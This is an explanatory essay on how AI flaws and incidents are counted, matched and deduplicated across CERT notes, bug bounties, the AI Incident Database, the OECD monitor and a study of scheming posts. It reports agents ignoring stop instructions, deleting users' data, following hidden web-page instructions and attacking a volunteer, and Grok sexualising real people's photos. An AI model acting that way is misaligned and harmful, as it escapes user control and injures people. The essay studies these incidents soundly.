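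When many products run the same unmodified model, its developer may be able to fix a flaw for all of them at once. But the flaw may appear in only some of the products, because each company adds its own instructions and filters. A company whose product never shows the failure may be relying on a filter that a reworded prompt would get past.

Some flaws also transfer between models from different developers. The CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two ways to bypass AI services' safeguards, one affecting eight services and the other seven of the same eight. Almost identical wording worked on all of them. These failures could be counted as one if we count published notes, two if we count methods, eight if we count services, or fifteen if we count each combination of method and service. Under CVE's default for products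 that may or may not share code, the count would be closest to fifteen, if these failures count as vulnerabilities at all.

DeepSeek told the centre that this was a traditional jailbreak and not a flaw in its system's architecture. The note lists DeepSeek's service among those affected by both methods, but its table of developers' responses marks DeepSeek "not affected" by one and "unknown" for the other. So even the count of fifteen combinations depends on whether "affected" means that the method works or that the developer accepts that its system is vulnerable.

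When the same wording works on two models, that is evidence that they fail by the same mechanism. Their flaws can still be separate, like those of the two furniture shops with outdated pages.

### How little fifty clean runs prove

People often check whether two reports describe the same flaw by trying to reproduce the failure, but a model's answers can vary from run to run. If a failure appears in a fraction p of runs and the runs are independent, the chance of not seeing it in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure that appears in 2 per cent of runs, the chance of missing it in 50 is

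0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36.

A tester would therefore see nothing wrong in 50 runs about 36 per cent of the time. If two people each ran the same question 50 times on the same model, there would be a 46 per cent chance that one of them saw the failure and the other didn't (2 × 0.36 × 0.64). They might easily conclude they had different versions, or that only one of them had found a real flaw.

The same arithmetic applies to checking a fix. If a failure occurs in 2 per cent of runs, a change that did nothing would still pass a 50-run test more than a third of the time. The tester needs 149 clean runs to reduce that chance to below 5 per cent. Fifty clean runs make a failure rate above about 6 per cent unlikely, but they can't rule out 2 per cent.

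These figures assume that the runs are independent, and often they aren't. Suppose a developer is trying out a new version on 2 per cent of its users, and that version always fails. The failure rate across all users is still 2 per cent, but a tester with the old version will never see the failure. The chance that a randomly chosen tester sees no failures in 50 runs is now 98 per cent.

Reproducing a failure doesn't prove that the same flaw caused it both times either, since the furniture shop's chatbot could quote a figure from the old page once and make up the same figure the next time.

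Some developers accept only failures that are easy to reproduce. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, which pays outsiders for finding safety problems, covers attacks in which someone else's text takes control of a user's AI agent, but only if the behaviour can be reproduced at least half the time. This rule makes reports easier to check and match, but it excludes a failure that appears in 2 per cent of runs, which would still occur about 20,000 times in a million uses.

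Chance also affects results near the cut-off. If a reviewer makes ten attempts and requires five failures, a flaw with a true failure rate of 40 per cent will qualify about 37 per cent of the time, while one with a true rate of 60 per cent will not qualify about 17 per cent of the time. Two researchers could submit the same flaw and get different decisions, and anyone comparing the decisions might think they had submitted two different flaws.

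### Duplicates in AI flaw reporting

Existing reporting channels tend to produce duplicate reports of flaws that affect several developers. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. A researcher who wants to tell every affected developer therefore has to fill in a different form for each, and one discovery becomes several reports in several formats. If the researcher tells only one developer, the others may never hear about the flaw.

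Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a reporting form that can send one description of a flaw to many developers, security agencies and databases at once. In their sample report, the description has an identifier. Recipients that kept this identifier could recognise copies of the same report, just as car crashes are easier to match when companies cite each other's Report IDs. The identifier wouldn't help if two researchers found the same flaw independently, because their reports would have different identifiers. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally, so it can't compare a new report with earlier ones. This means there is no central list of unpatched flaws to steal, but recipients have to match reports themselves.

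The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) distinguishes reports from vulnerabilities. AVID's *Database* defines a report as one concrete occurrence with supporting evidence and a vulnerability as a recurring failure mode, which is broader than a vulnerability in CVE's sense. An example in AVID's older documentation is a single vulnerability entry for gender bias in the language model bert-base-uncased, supported by two reports of the bias, measured in different contexts with different data. This grouping doesn't require evidence that one fix would remove both biases, so AVID avoids the problems of the separate-fix test. But an engineer who corrects one bias can't assume the other is gone.

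AVID's entries can also differ in breadth. According to AVID's *Base Classes*, also part of the older documentation, a vulnerability may concern a dataset, a model or a whole system. If ten models learned the same bias from one dataset, an editor could make one entry for the dataset or one for each model.

When a flaw affects several models, 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme for AI flaws, lists them all under one report. Its public table shows a primary model and the number of others affected, and readers can filter for flaws that affect more than one model. This keeps a widespread flaw from looking like a series of unrelated ones. But a reader who counts reports will give a flaw in one model the same weight as a flaw in twelve.

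Bounties also give people a financial stake in the answer, because programmes commonly pay only the first person to report a flaw. A developer saves money by calling a paraphrase a duplicate, while the researcher who submitted it is paid only if it counts as new. As with the World Trade Center insurance, it would help to agree on a definition before anyone knows who will benefit. For example, a developer could promise to treat a second submission as a duplicate only if a change made in response to the first also stopped the second, which would have to produce no failures in 149 runs. The change would have to be to the model or to what it is allowed to do, because a filter on the first researcher's wording would make almost every paraphrase look new. The developer would also have to make the change before seeing the second submission, since it could otherwise train the model on both at once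 and call any two flaws the same.

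## How AI incident databases separate events, episodes and variants

The AI Incident Database (AIID) collects harmful events, so its editors can record a failure without knowing which flaw caused it. But whenever someone submits an article or a court filing, the editors have to decide whether it describes anything new. Since 1 October 2026, they have used Version 2 of Atherton and McGregor's guide. Its rules are defaults, and editors may depart from a rule if following it would make a record less accurate, less clear or less fair to the evidence.

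### Sorting a new source

An editor first searches the database for the event under every likely name, including the system, the place and any court case. There are then four possibilities:

1. If the database already has the event, the editor attaches the source to that incident as another report.
2. If the source describes a different event with the same system, similar causes and similar harms, the editor considers recording a variant of the earlier incident.
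3. If the event differs meaningfully in its actors, system, mechanism, setting or harm, the editor creates a new incident and may link it to the earlier one as related.
4. If the source describes no qualifying event, the editor records an issue or leaves the source out.

Suppose the AIID already has an incident for the Leeds customer who relied on the furniture shop's old refund rule. A second newspaper's article about her is another report of that incident. The Cork customer's loss is a different event, but it involves the same chatbot, outdated page and kind of harm, so it could be a variant. A customer of the rival shop dealt with a different chatbot, so that loss is a new incident. If a blogger finds the old page before any customer has relied on it, the blog post describes an issue.

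An event that nearly caused harm can also be an incident, but normally only if something outside the system prevented the harm. For example, it counts as near harm if a robot starts swinging its arm dangerously and a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down.

McGregor and colleagues proposed an "issue" category in 2022 because the AIID had a queue of sources that described a risk but no event. At least nine of them concerned facial recognition that Israeli security forces used at checkpoints. One option was to leave these sources out until someone reported that the system had misidentified a Palestinian. Recording them as issues made them available without claiming that a misidentification had happened.

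The word "issue" has not become standard. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, use it for a condition of the system itself, which is close to a flaw, while the AIID's issues also include general concerns. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, expected to bring the AIID's issues into line with the OECD's hazards, but the 2026 guide still calls them issues.

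### Lawsuits and recalls

Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, lawsuits, recalls, sanctions, apologies and regulators' investigations go into the same record as the event that led to them, because they are later stages of that event. If a local newspaper reports that a robotaxi blocked an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, the regulator's notice is filed with the newspaper article. Otherwise an event would count again each time somebody responded to it, and countries where people sue readily would seem to have more AI failures than they do.

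Editors can still add new incidents because of a recall notice if it reveals events that nobody had recorded. If a notice mentions three crashes and the database has only one of them, the notice is a response to that crash and evidence for two new incidents. A class action may also reveal harm that has been going on for years. The editor should date that incident from the earliest documented harm, and use the date of the lawsuit only if the earlier date cannot be established.

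Sometimes editors have little information beyond an investigation. Paeth and colleagues mention a record of a US investigation into Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents. They explain that reports on such crashes often lack the technical details needed to tell them apart. The AIID therefore has a record that covers more than a dozen crashes, while others cover a single crash.

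### Episodes and campaigns

An incident in the AIID can be a "traceable episode" instead of a single event. The database has one record for the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against many families. Some of their children went into foster care. Paeth and colleagues point out that it isn't clear when the algorithm was first used or when the harm ended. They also describe a tension between keeping everything in one record and treating each family's experience as a separate incident.

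For continuing harms, Atherton and McGregor want the source to describe a bounded use of a system and traceable decisions. If the source offers only a statistical disparity, they recommend recording an issue. Some older records might not pass this test. In one, YouTube allegedly recommended videos about election fraud more often to people who already doubted the result. Paeth and colleagues aren't sure that any individual viewer suffered harm, but they count the danger to society. The new guide applies by default to new incidents and those editors are actively revising, so the older records may well stay as they are.

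The guide has a separate rule for campaigns, such as a series of fake videos that one group makes to influence an election. A campaign may be one incident if the source describes it as a bounded operation with the same actors, tools, targets and objective. Part of a campaign may also have its own record if it has, for example, a date, victim, place or consequence that someone might want to look up separately. The editor should then link the two records as related, and may attach the same report to both. Editors shouldn't create a record for every post, image or target just because they can.

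Editors already worked roughly this way before the rule existed. By 2024 they had several records of long-running Russian disinformation campaigns and a separate one for a deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president. The deepfake had received enough coverage to be described on its own. Version 2 explicitly allows both kinds of record to exist side by side.

Recording an event both on its own and as part of a campaign makes information easier to find but complicates counting. If one record covers a campaign of fifty fake videos and another covers just one of those videos, a researcher who adds up the records will count that video twice unless the editors linked the records and the researcher follows the link.

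### Why the AIID introduced variants

McGregor and colleagues explained the need for variants with another checkpoint example, in which somebody reports every person whom the facial recognition system misidentified. Treating each misidentification as a separate incident would take up editors' time and create more work for the people who investigate and classify incidents, but combining them all would lose the details of individual cases.

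Their answer was to record the first event in full and list later ones beneath it as variants. They proposed numbering the variants so that people could still cite each one. The seventh variant of Incident 20, for example, would be AIID:20.7.

In their December 2022 announcement, McGregor and colleagues hoped that variants would save time and also help them collect large sets of inputs that had led AI systems to cause harm. Developers could use these inputs to test new systems. A variant therefore doesn't need a published source, and anyone who has seen a similar failure can submit one through the incident's page.

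Generative AI was expected to make the rise in incidents almost vertical when the AI Incident Database (AIID) had slightly over 400 of them. It had 1,460 by about the middle of 2026, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, an average increase of roughly 25 a month. The AIID depends on people to send in sources, and 123 named contributors had supplied 84 per cent of its 5,866 submissions. The number of incidents therefore partly reflects how much those contributors noticed and how much the editors could process, so it doesn't show that failures were rarer than expected.

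### Two definitions of a variant

The definition of a variant has changed since 2022. McGregor and colleagues required the same causes, similar harms and the same AI systems as a known incident. Atherton and McGregor require the same system, "substantially similar" causes and "substantially similar" harms. This relaxes the condition on causes and perhaps tightens the one on harms, although their guide's detailed section on variants uses only "similar" for both. The AIID's public pages still describe a variant as having the same causes, harms and system.

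The wording matters if a medical chatbot twice recommends a double dose, once because of a faulty update and once because someone deleted a line from its instructions. The causes differ, so the second failure is not a variant under the 2022 definition. An editor using the 2026 definition could argue that the failures are substantially similar because both resulted from careless changes to the same product.

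Editors may also create a new incident for an event that meets all three conditions for a variant, if listing it as a variant would obscure its historical importance or the fact that it involved different actors or places. The database's incident total therefore depends partly on the editors' judgment about which repetitions should be listed separately.

Variants seem to be uncommon in practice, although apparently nobody has published a total. In 2024, Paeth and colleagues still described them as an AIID proposal. The pages for the Grok incidents discussed below list no variants, even though Grok produced a very large number of similar images.

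### Unknown models, hidden causes and changed products

Each of the three conditions can be hard to check. Suppose two hospitals' chatbots tell patients to take a double dose, and neither hospital will name its supplier. If an editor doesn't know which system was involved in either event, Atherton and McGregor consider it safer to link the two as related incidents than to call one a variant of the other. They also warn editors not to guess who built a system from its style or popularity.

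If the hospitals later reveal that they bought the same product, one event could become a variant of the other, reducing two incidents to one. The same thing happens to CVE IDs when companies reveal that their products share code. In both cases, the count is higher before the disclosure, although the number of failures is the same.

Knowing the model may not be enough either, because people disagree about what a system includes. McGregor and colleagues expected to group failures under models such as GPT-3. The 2026 guide defines an AI system as an arrangement that may include the interface, data, human operators and workflow. If both furniture shops' chatbots run on the same model, an editor following the older approach could group their failures. The failures probably belong to different systems under the 2026 definition, because each shop has its own documents.

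An incident's cause is usually harder to find out than the names involved. *The Agent Incident Registry* compares several collections and finds that the OECD monitor, AIAAIC and a project that classifies AIID incidents have no explicit field for an AI agent's failure mechanism. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) explain in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that public databases depend on voluntarily provided information, which seldom includes records of what an agent read, reasoned and did.

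Suppose an AI agent sends a customer's private files to a stranger, and a week later does the same with another customer's files. In one case it followed an instruction hidden on a web page, and in the other it misunderstood what the customer wanted. Newspaper articles about the two cases might be almost identical, and an editor could easily record the second as a variant of the first. The agent's activity log would show that the two cases had different causes.

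Even a complete log wouldn't settle every case, because Ezell and colleagues describe a chain of causes that can include the system's design, the circumstances of its use, and an error in how it understood or carried out the task. If two owners each gave their agent more access than it needed, but one agent followed a hidden instruction and the other misread a request, whether the failures had "substantially similar causes" would depend on which part of the chain the editor considered.

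Editors could show this doubt in the record. Paeth and colleagues describe a classification of technical causes that marks each one as known or potential. By 2024 people had applied it to 188 of the database's more than 750 incidents. A label such as "potential variant" would similarly mark an uncertain relationship between two events, and a researcher could count them both as one incident and as two.

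A product can also change while its name stays the same. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering. If ChatGPT's flattery led one user into a bad investment on 20 April and another on 27 April, the product name would be the same in both cases, but the update could have caused only the second failure.

Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to assume that a system named in 2022 is technically the same as one with that name in 2026. However, they don't specify how much a system must change before it counts as a different one when classifying variants. Editors could sensibly treat a shared name as enough to establish that the system is the same only when there is no sign of a relevant change between the two events. They could then call the 27 April case a related incident, and reconsider if the update turned out to have made no difference.

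### The Grok images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of real people, including children. They replied to photographs with requests such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok posted the results publicly. According to The Quint, the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample that Grok produced nearly 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 9 January, or about 250,000 a day, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children.

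The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1329* covers most of this in one record with 29 reports. The record begins on 25 December 2025, and its articles describe victims, a British investigation, the decisions by Indonesia and Malaysia to block Grok, and lawsuits by the mother of one of Musk's children and by a British member of parliament. The latest dated article is from 28 July 2026, seven months after the first images, as the rule on later stages would lead us to expect.

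The AI Incident Database has a separate record, Incident 1385, for one part of the episode. On 7 January, the day an immigration agent shot and killed Renée Good in Minneapolis, users asked Grok to put her in a bikini. An editor's note identifies this record as part of Incident 1329, and its only report, a Mother Jones article, is also attached to that incident's record.

Incident 1385 probably also qualifies as a variant, since it involved the same system, method and harm as the other cases. A separate record seems reasonable because the incident has its own date, place and victim. But the two people who sued are also identifiable victims, and the main record covers their cases. The guide permits either choice, so we can't infer from the number of records how many victims had a documented story.

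The separate record also affects statistics about types of harm. Software classified Incident 1329 as exposure to toxic content, but Incident 1385 as "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation". A researcher using these labels would count two kinds of harm, even though Grok did the same thing to different people.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1511* (2026) covers users who asked Grok to remove the black boxes or blurring that hid the faces of children and women in photographs from the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The investigative group Bellingcat examined 31 such requests from 30 January to 5 February and found that Grok generated images for 27 of them. An editor could justify a new incident because the users wanted to reveal people's identities rather than undress them. But the record has no visible link to Incident 1329, so someone studying Grok would have to find the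 two records separately.

The OECD's monitor, which groups news articles automatically, divided the story differently. It has at least ten records about Grok's images dated between 2 January and 10 February. The earliest is *Grok AI Generates Sexualized Images of Minors, Prompting Global Outcry* (2026). Another, *Grok AI Generates Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Prompting Global Backlash and Regulatory Action* (2026), includes Indonesia's decision to block Grok, which the AIID treats as a later stage of Incident 1329. But *Grok AI Generates Harmful Deepfakes, Prompting Investigations and Institutional Withdrawals* (2026) combines the sexualised images with the attempts to reveal hidden faces, which the AIID records separately, so the OECD's records are not simply subdivisions of the AIID's.

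The table compares several ways to count the case.

| What someone counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Sexualised images, 29 December to 9 January | Nearly 3 million |
| People shown in them | Unknown, but 300,000 if each appears in ten images on average |
| OECD records | At least 10 |
| AIID records | 2, or 3 with the Epstein photographs |
| Episodes | 1, or more if later images belong to a new episode |

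The estimated number of images is the best measure of how much Grok produced, but the number of victims would better indicate how many people need help or compensation. There appears to be no published estimate of that number, and it can't be calculated from the number of images alone. The same number of images could mean 300,000 victims if each appeared in ten images on average, or 30,000 if each appeared in a hundred.

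A record for each image would be impractical. An editor who spent five minutes on each of 3 million images and worked 2,000 hours a year would need 125 years. Listing the images as variants would save some time, but it would mean inviting the public to submit more examples of sexual abuse, some of it involving children. The empty list of variants may therefore be the best choice. A single record with an estimate of the number of images and victims would be more useful than thousands of examples.

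### When an episode ends

The end of the Grok episode is harder to date than its beginning. X restricted image generation to paying subscribers after 9 January. AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed* examined a sample of the images Grok posted on X. Around half of those from 25 December to 1 January showed people in minimal clothing, compared with fewer than 10 per cent of those from 13 and 14 January. AI Forensics took this as a sign that xAI or X had added some safeguards.

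Some images continued to appear. The OECD's *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026) covers a Reuters investigation published in early February. Months later, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, WIRED found dozens of sexualised images and videos on Grok's website. People had made them with the Grok Imagine tool.

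If the episode lasts until Grok stops producing such images, all of these belong to it. If it ends when safeguards take effect, the February images belong to a new incident, because users had to get past restrictions that didn't exist in December. The cause is then different, although Grok's name and the harm are the same. The case for a new record is even stronger for the images on Grok's website, since users made them with another tool on another site. But Incident 1329 already includes an article about Grok's separate app, even though its title mentions only replies on X.

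An end date would at least show which images a record covers. *Why We Need to Know More* (Turri and Dzombak, 2023) lists both a beginning and an ending date among the AIID's fields, but the public page for Incident 1329 has only the date in December. Editors could add the date of the last event they included without claiming that the harm had stopped, and a researcher would know that anything later needed another record.

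### Incidents and controversies

The AIAAIC Repository defines its entries more loosely than the AIID because it also records controversies. A controversy is a public disagreement that may begin before anyone can identify a harmful event. Facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints could therefore enter AIAAIC as soon as people objected to it, while the AIID had to create a new category to include it.

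The boundaries of a controversy depend on what people are arguing about. Several events can contribute to one controversy. For example, different victims' stories can all lead to a dispute about whether X should let Grok edit photographs. One event can also start several controversies. People criticised X for allowing the images, and then for limiting image generation to paying subscribers instead of ending it. Editors who agree about what Grok did could still disagree about whether the decision to limit it to subscribers started a new controversy.

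Dates don't help much to separate the entries because, according to Turri and Dzombak's comparison, AIAAIC gave only a year. Two waves of similar images from one system in the same year would have the same date, even if they were several months apart.

AIAAIC is useful for studying how the public reacts to AI because it includes disputes that never involve a documented injury, but this makes it less useful for estimating how often AI systems cause harm. A researcher who combines AIAAIC with the AIID should first separate the controversies from the incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* avoids part of the problem by following the AIID and counting each harmful event or continuing episode, together with any later lawsuits or investigations, as one incident.

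### How developers describe their own failures

The companies behind AI systems often have the best information about what went wrong, but they seldom report it. *Whose Risks Count?* examined 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with US securities regulators and found that the companies themselves had reported fewer than 2 per cent of them.

When developers do describe a failure, they may use a different unit from everyone else. OpenAI described GPT-4o's flattery as a problem with one update, not as a series of conversations. In the Grok case, xAI referred to "lapses in safeguards". Such descriptions can help engineers decide what to change, but they don't show how many people were harmed.

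A developer can also choose a category that makes the number very small. According to The Quint, Musk claimed to have seen "literally zero" nude images of minors. The estimate of 23,000 was for sexualised images that appeared to show children, which could include a child in a bikini. So Musk's statement wouldn't disprove the estimate even if it were accurate.

Some developers publish rates instead of cases. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that around 0.15 per cent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. *A pragmatic classification framework* gives a figure of about 850 million weekly users for December 2025, at which the rate would amount to nearly 1.3 million people a week. The chatbot may have responded well in some of these conversations, so this is not a failure rate, but it covers far more conversations than any list of cases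 could.

The AIID made a single record of OpenAI's statement. *A pragmatic classification framework* searched the database for chatbots that had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, and that record was one of 12 matches for 2025. Software estimated that the 12 records represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Almost all of these came from two records, the one about OpenAI's statement and one about chatbot characters on several platforms. Six of the others each involved one person.

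The difference would be easier to handle if developers published how many conversations each failure affected, how many people were in them, and how many separate changes or faults caused it. The AIID could still give the failure one record. Researchers could then choose the number that suited their question instead of guessing it from the text.

### What the law asks companies to report

As Ezell and colleagues note, the OECD defines an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" that leads to certain harms. A thousand dangerous answers could therefore count as one incident, but the definition includes no test for when separate events form a series.

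Reporting laws tend to focus on how serious an incident is. Under the European Union's AI Act, providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents to national authorities once the relevant rules apply. Providers of general-purpose models classified as posing a systemic risk report to the EU's AI Office. *A pragmatic classification framework* notes that nobody is required to combine or publish these reports, so two authorities could each hold reports on only part of the same episode.

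California's law on frontier AI and New York's, which applies from 2027, cover only a handful of developers. Both laws deal with catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over an AI system. According to Wei and Heim, China's 2023 rules instead require companies that offer generative AI to report illegal content itself to the government.

When a law covers only serious incidents, the way a company groups events can determine whether it has to report anything. Suppose a law requires companies to report any incident that injures more than 50 people, and a faulty update to a medical chatbot makes 200 users ill. The company must report the update if it counts as one incident, but not if each answer counts as a separate incident, because then no incident injured more than one person.

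The US crash-reporting order for automated vehicles avoids this problem because companies report individual crashes. If one software fault causes three crashes that meet the order's criteria, the company reports all three. Chatbots rarely cause anything as easy to recognise as a collision, so a law on them would need a different rule. It could require a company to report injuries once more than 50 of the same kind had involved one product within 30 days. The company would then have to report the 200 illnesses before anyone had established that the update caused them.

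## Merging incident reports by machine

Each time someone submits a source to the AI Incident Database (AIID), an editor searches by hand for an existing record. This is manageable for a database that gains about 25 incidents a month. The news service behind the OECD's monitor processes over 150,000 articles a day, so the OECD uses software for the matching. Researchers who collect social media posts or pool several databases often do the same.

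### From texts to groups

Most matching programs turn each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, and look for texts whose vectors are close together. They then check whether each close pair describes the same event, and form groups from the pairs that match.

The simplest vectors count words. Suppose one post reads "Claude deleted my database" and another reads "Claude deleted my photos". If the program ignores "my", which is too common to be informative, each post has three words and they share two. Programs usually measure closeness by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

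cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top line multiplies the vectors' matching entries and adds the results, and the bottom line multiplies the vectors' lengths. If every word counts as 1, the two posts have a similarity of 2 / (√3 × √3) ≈ 0.67. Posts with the same words in the same proportions score 1, and posts with no words in common score 0.

A method called TF-IDF gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection. If hundreds of posts mention Claude and deletion but few mention databases or photos, the first two words might get a weight of 1 and the others 3. The similarity then drops to 2/11 ≈ 0.18, which is an improvement, since the posts describe different losses. But a third post, "AI agent wiped production data", scores 0 against the first because they share no words, even though both might be about the same event.

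Embeddings help match reports that describe the same incident in different words. An embedding is a vector from a neural network trained to place texts with similar meanings close together, so "wiped" ends up near "deleted". Embeddings are less useful for telling apart similar incidents, such as two users each losing a database on different days. The users' posts mean almost the same thing, and the details that distinguish them, such as a date or a company's name, may barely change the vector.

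Programs therefore often use similarity only to pick candidates, and leave the decision to a fixed rule or to a language model that reads both texts. Picking candidates first also leaves far fewer pairs to compare. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* counted 14,530 incidents and hazards in the OECD monitor, enough to form about 106 million pairs.

### Four hundred thousand pairs

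A set of n reports contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 895 reports form 400,065 pairs. If all 895 describe different events, a program that judges 99.9 per cent of the pairs correctly will still make about 400 wrong matches.

The damage depends on how the program forms its groups. The simplest way is to group any two reports connected by a chain of matches. If A matches B and B matches C, all three go together, even if the program compared A with C and found no match. As with aliases in vulnerability databases, this works if every match is correct. But a program matches reports by resemblance, and each report in a chain can look much like the next while the first and last have little in common.

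If the 400 wrong matches fell at random, chaining would reduce the 895 reports to about 495 groups, since nearly every wrong match would join two groups that should be separate. If the program instead made two errors per thousand pairs, only about 185 groups would remain, and one of them would contain roughly 650 reports. Doubling the error rate has such a large effect because the average report would then have more than one wrong match, so the chains would start to join together.

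Real errors occur mostly between reports that resemble each other, rather than at random. But a heavily reported event gives a program many more chances to link it wrongly to another event. If 112 of the 895 posts describe one event, they form 112 × 783 = 87,696 pairs with the other posts. One error per thousand pairs would then produce about 88 false links between that event and others.

A program can reduce chaining by using average linkage, which merges two groups only if the average similarity between their members is high enough. The poor match between A and C then counts against putting them together.

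### From 895 posts to 698 incidents

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) used average linkage first and chains afterwards. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that an AI system's users or developers didn't intend. They searched the social network X for screenshots and transcripts of scheming or related behaviour, such as an agent ignoring an instruction to stop. A language model scored the posts for the strength of their evidence, and 895 posts from October 2025 to March 2026 scored at least 5 out of 9. The researchers reduced these posts to 698 incidents in three stages, and they report a 4.9-fold rise in these incidents.

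A language model had written short summaries of the posts. In the first stage, a program compared these summaries using TF-IDF on single words and two-word phrases. It grouped posts whose summaries had an average similarity of at least 0.45, which left 809 groups.

The second stage was meant to catch posts that described one incident in different words. The program merged two groups if they mentioned the same product and the same kind of action, such as Claude and deleting data. All the posts in the two groups also had to fall within 60 days of one another, and their average similarity had to be at least 0.15. These merges could form chains. The program made 119 merges, leaving 690 groups.

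The third stage was a review of every group with three or more posts. It merged two groups about an agent that had published a blog post attacking a volunteer who rejected its code, and it split two other groups into separate posts, which raised the total by eight. Shaffer Shane and colleagues call this a manual review, but they list Claude Opus 4.6 as the software for it, so a language model apparently did at least some of the work.

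One of the groups they split was a chain of six posts about Claude deleting different users' data. The first, on 27 December, concerned the files of a phone app, and the last, on 4 March, concerned a Downloads folder. These two posts were 67 days apart, so the 60-day rule would have kept them separate if the program had compared them directly, but the posts in between connected them. A shorter limit would have caused other mistakes by separating posts about the same incident. Eleven posts about a single deletion of a user's home directory were spread over 90 days, a longer period than the six posts about separate deletions.

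The other group contained five posts about Replit, a company whose AI agent writes software. The review split them into five incidents. But the researchers describe two of the posts as being about the deletion of one production database, two as being about the loss of one codebase, and the fifth as a round-up of mishaps with several companies' agents. The review therefore seems to have undone a wrong merge but missed two correct ones. The database deletion may also have happened outside the study's period. *The Agent Incident Registry* dates the deletion of a live Replit database during a code freeze to July 2025, and the first of the five posts, which also mentions a code freeze, is from October.

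These errors hardly affect the total, but one story has a much larger effect. Merging the 112 posts about an agent that deleted a user's emails accounts for 111 of the 197 posts that the three stages removed. The researchers found only 86 duplicates among the other 783 posts.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that the true number of incidents could be slightly higher or lower. Their lists of products and actions don't cover every case, and they didn't review groups of two posts. The larger groups that they describe account for 152 of the 197 removed posts. If those groups are right, wrong merges hid at most 45 incidents, which would make the total 743 instead of 698. There is no similar limit on missed merges, since any of the 698 incidents could still be duplicates of each other.

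### The OECD's ten nearest summaries

The OECD's monitor has to match new articles every day, without knowing what newspapers will publish next. Since November 2024, according to the OECD, it has worked as follows:

1. Event Registry, a news-monitoring service, groups articles about the same happening into clusters. The monitor takes about 1,000 clusters a day that have AI-related tags.
2. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini filters out clusters that seem irrelevant, and the larger GPT-4o classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or neither.
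3. The models also classify each article separately, and the cluster takes the most common label among its articles.
4. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes a title, a summary and other details from three of the articles, each from a different outlet.
5. The program finds the ten existing records whose summaries have the closest embeddings, and o3-mini judges whether the new cluster belongs with any of them. If it doesn't, the program creates a new record.

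Articles therefore go through two rounds of merging, first at Event Registry and then in the last step. If Event Registry puts two events in one cluster, no later step is designed to separate them.

Checking only ten records keeps the work manageable, but o3-mini can't choose a record outside those ten. The right record could easily be left out in the case of Grok's sexualised images, which already had at least ten records. If an eleventh was the right match for a new cluster, the others might fill all ten places. A newer model would probably assess the ten candidates better than o3-mini, but it still couldn't choose the missing record.

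The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD chose this period to capture the peak of media coverage, and warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. The program may still reunite them with the original record when it compares summaries, but it writes each summary when it first adds the record. Suppose a chatbot gives a teenager dangerous advice in March and the family sues in August. The August articles may be mostly about the court, the lawyers and the company's defence, none of which appear in the March summary. The monitor may well count the lawsuit as a new incident, whereas the AIID's editors would file it with the original one.

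### Suggesting matches to an editor

Software can also suggest matches and leave the decision to a person. Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, using the AIID as it stood in October 2024, with 815 incidents and 3,805 reports. They gave each program a report's title and text and had it rank the incidents by how well they matched the report. They used three-quarters of the data to train the programs that needed training, an eighth to adjust them, and the remaining 475 reports for testing.

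| Method | Right incident among the top three |
|---|---|
| BM25, which matches words | 58.4% |
| BM25 with the help of a language model, T5 | 70.4% |
| Two cross-encoders, which read a report and an incident together | 51.3% and 66.6% |
| Three sentence transformers, which compare embeddings | 97.4% to 98.2% |

The best program found the right incident far less often when it had only titles, 77.2 per cent of the time. Text length made little difference.

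Russo and colleagues don't report how often the right incident came first, but we can estimate it from the mean reciprocal rank, which they do report. A program scores 1 if the right incident is first, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third and 0 otherwise. The best program averaged 0.963. Since the right incident was in the top three 98.2 per cent of the time, it must have been first about 94 to 95 per cent of the time. This is very good for a list of suggestions, but if the program attached reports without human confirmation, about one in twenty would go to the wrong incident.

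The test was also easier than an editor's job because every report had a matching incident. In practice, the first report of a new incident has no match. With 815 incidents among 3,805 reports, this must have been true of roughly one report in five. A program that only ranks incidents would still suggest three, all of them wrong. To be useful for these reports, it needs a rule for deciding when nothing matches, and Russo and colleagues didn't test one.

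The researchers appear to have divided the data by report instead of by incident, so the programs may have trained on other reports of the incidents in the test. In a separate experiment, they trained the best program on growing amounts of data, starting with the oldest reports. It ranked the right incident in its top three between 88.3 and 95.3 per cent of the time, and did worst with the third of five training sets. They suggest next testing the program with editors at work.

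### Pooling three databases

*Whose Risks Count?* combined the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor into 9,001 incidents. Of these, 2,872 came from the AIID and AIAAIC, which people curate, and 6,129 came only from the OECD's monitor.

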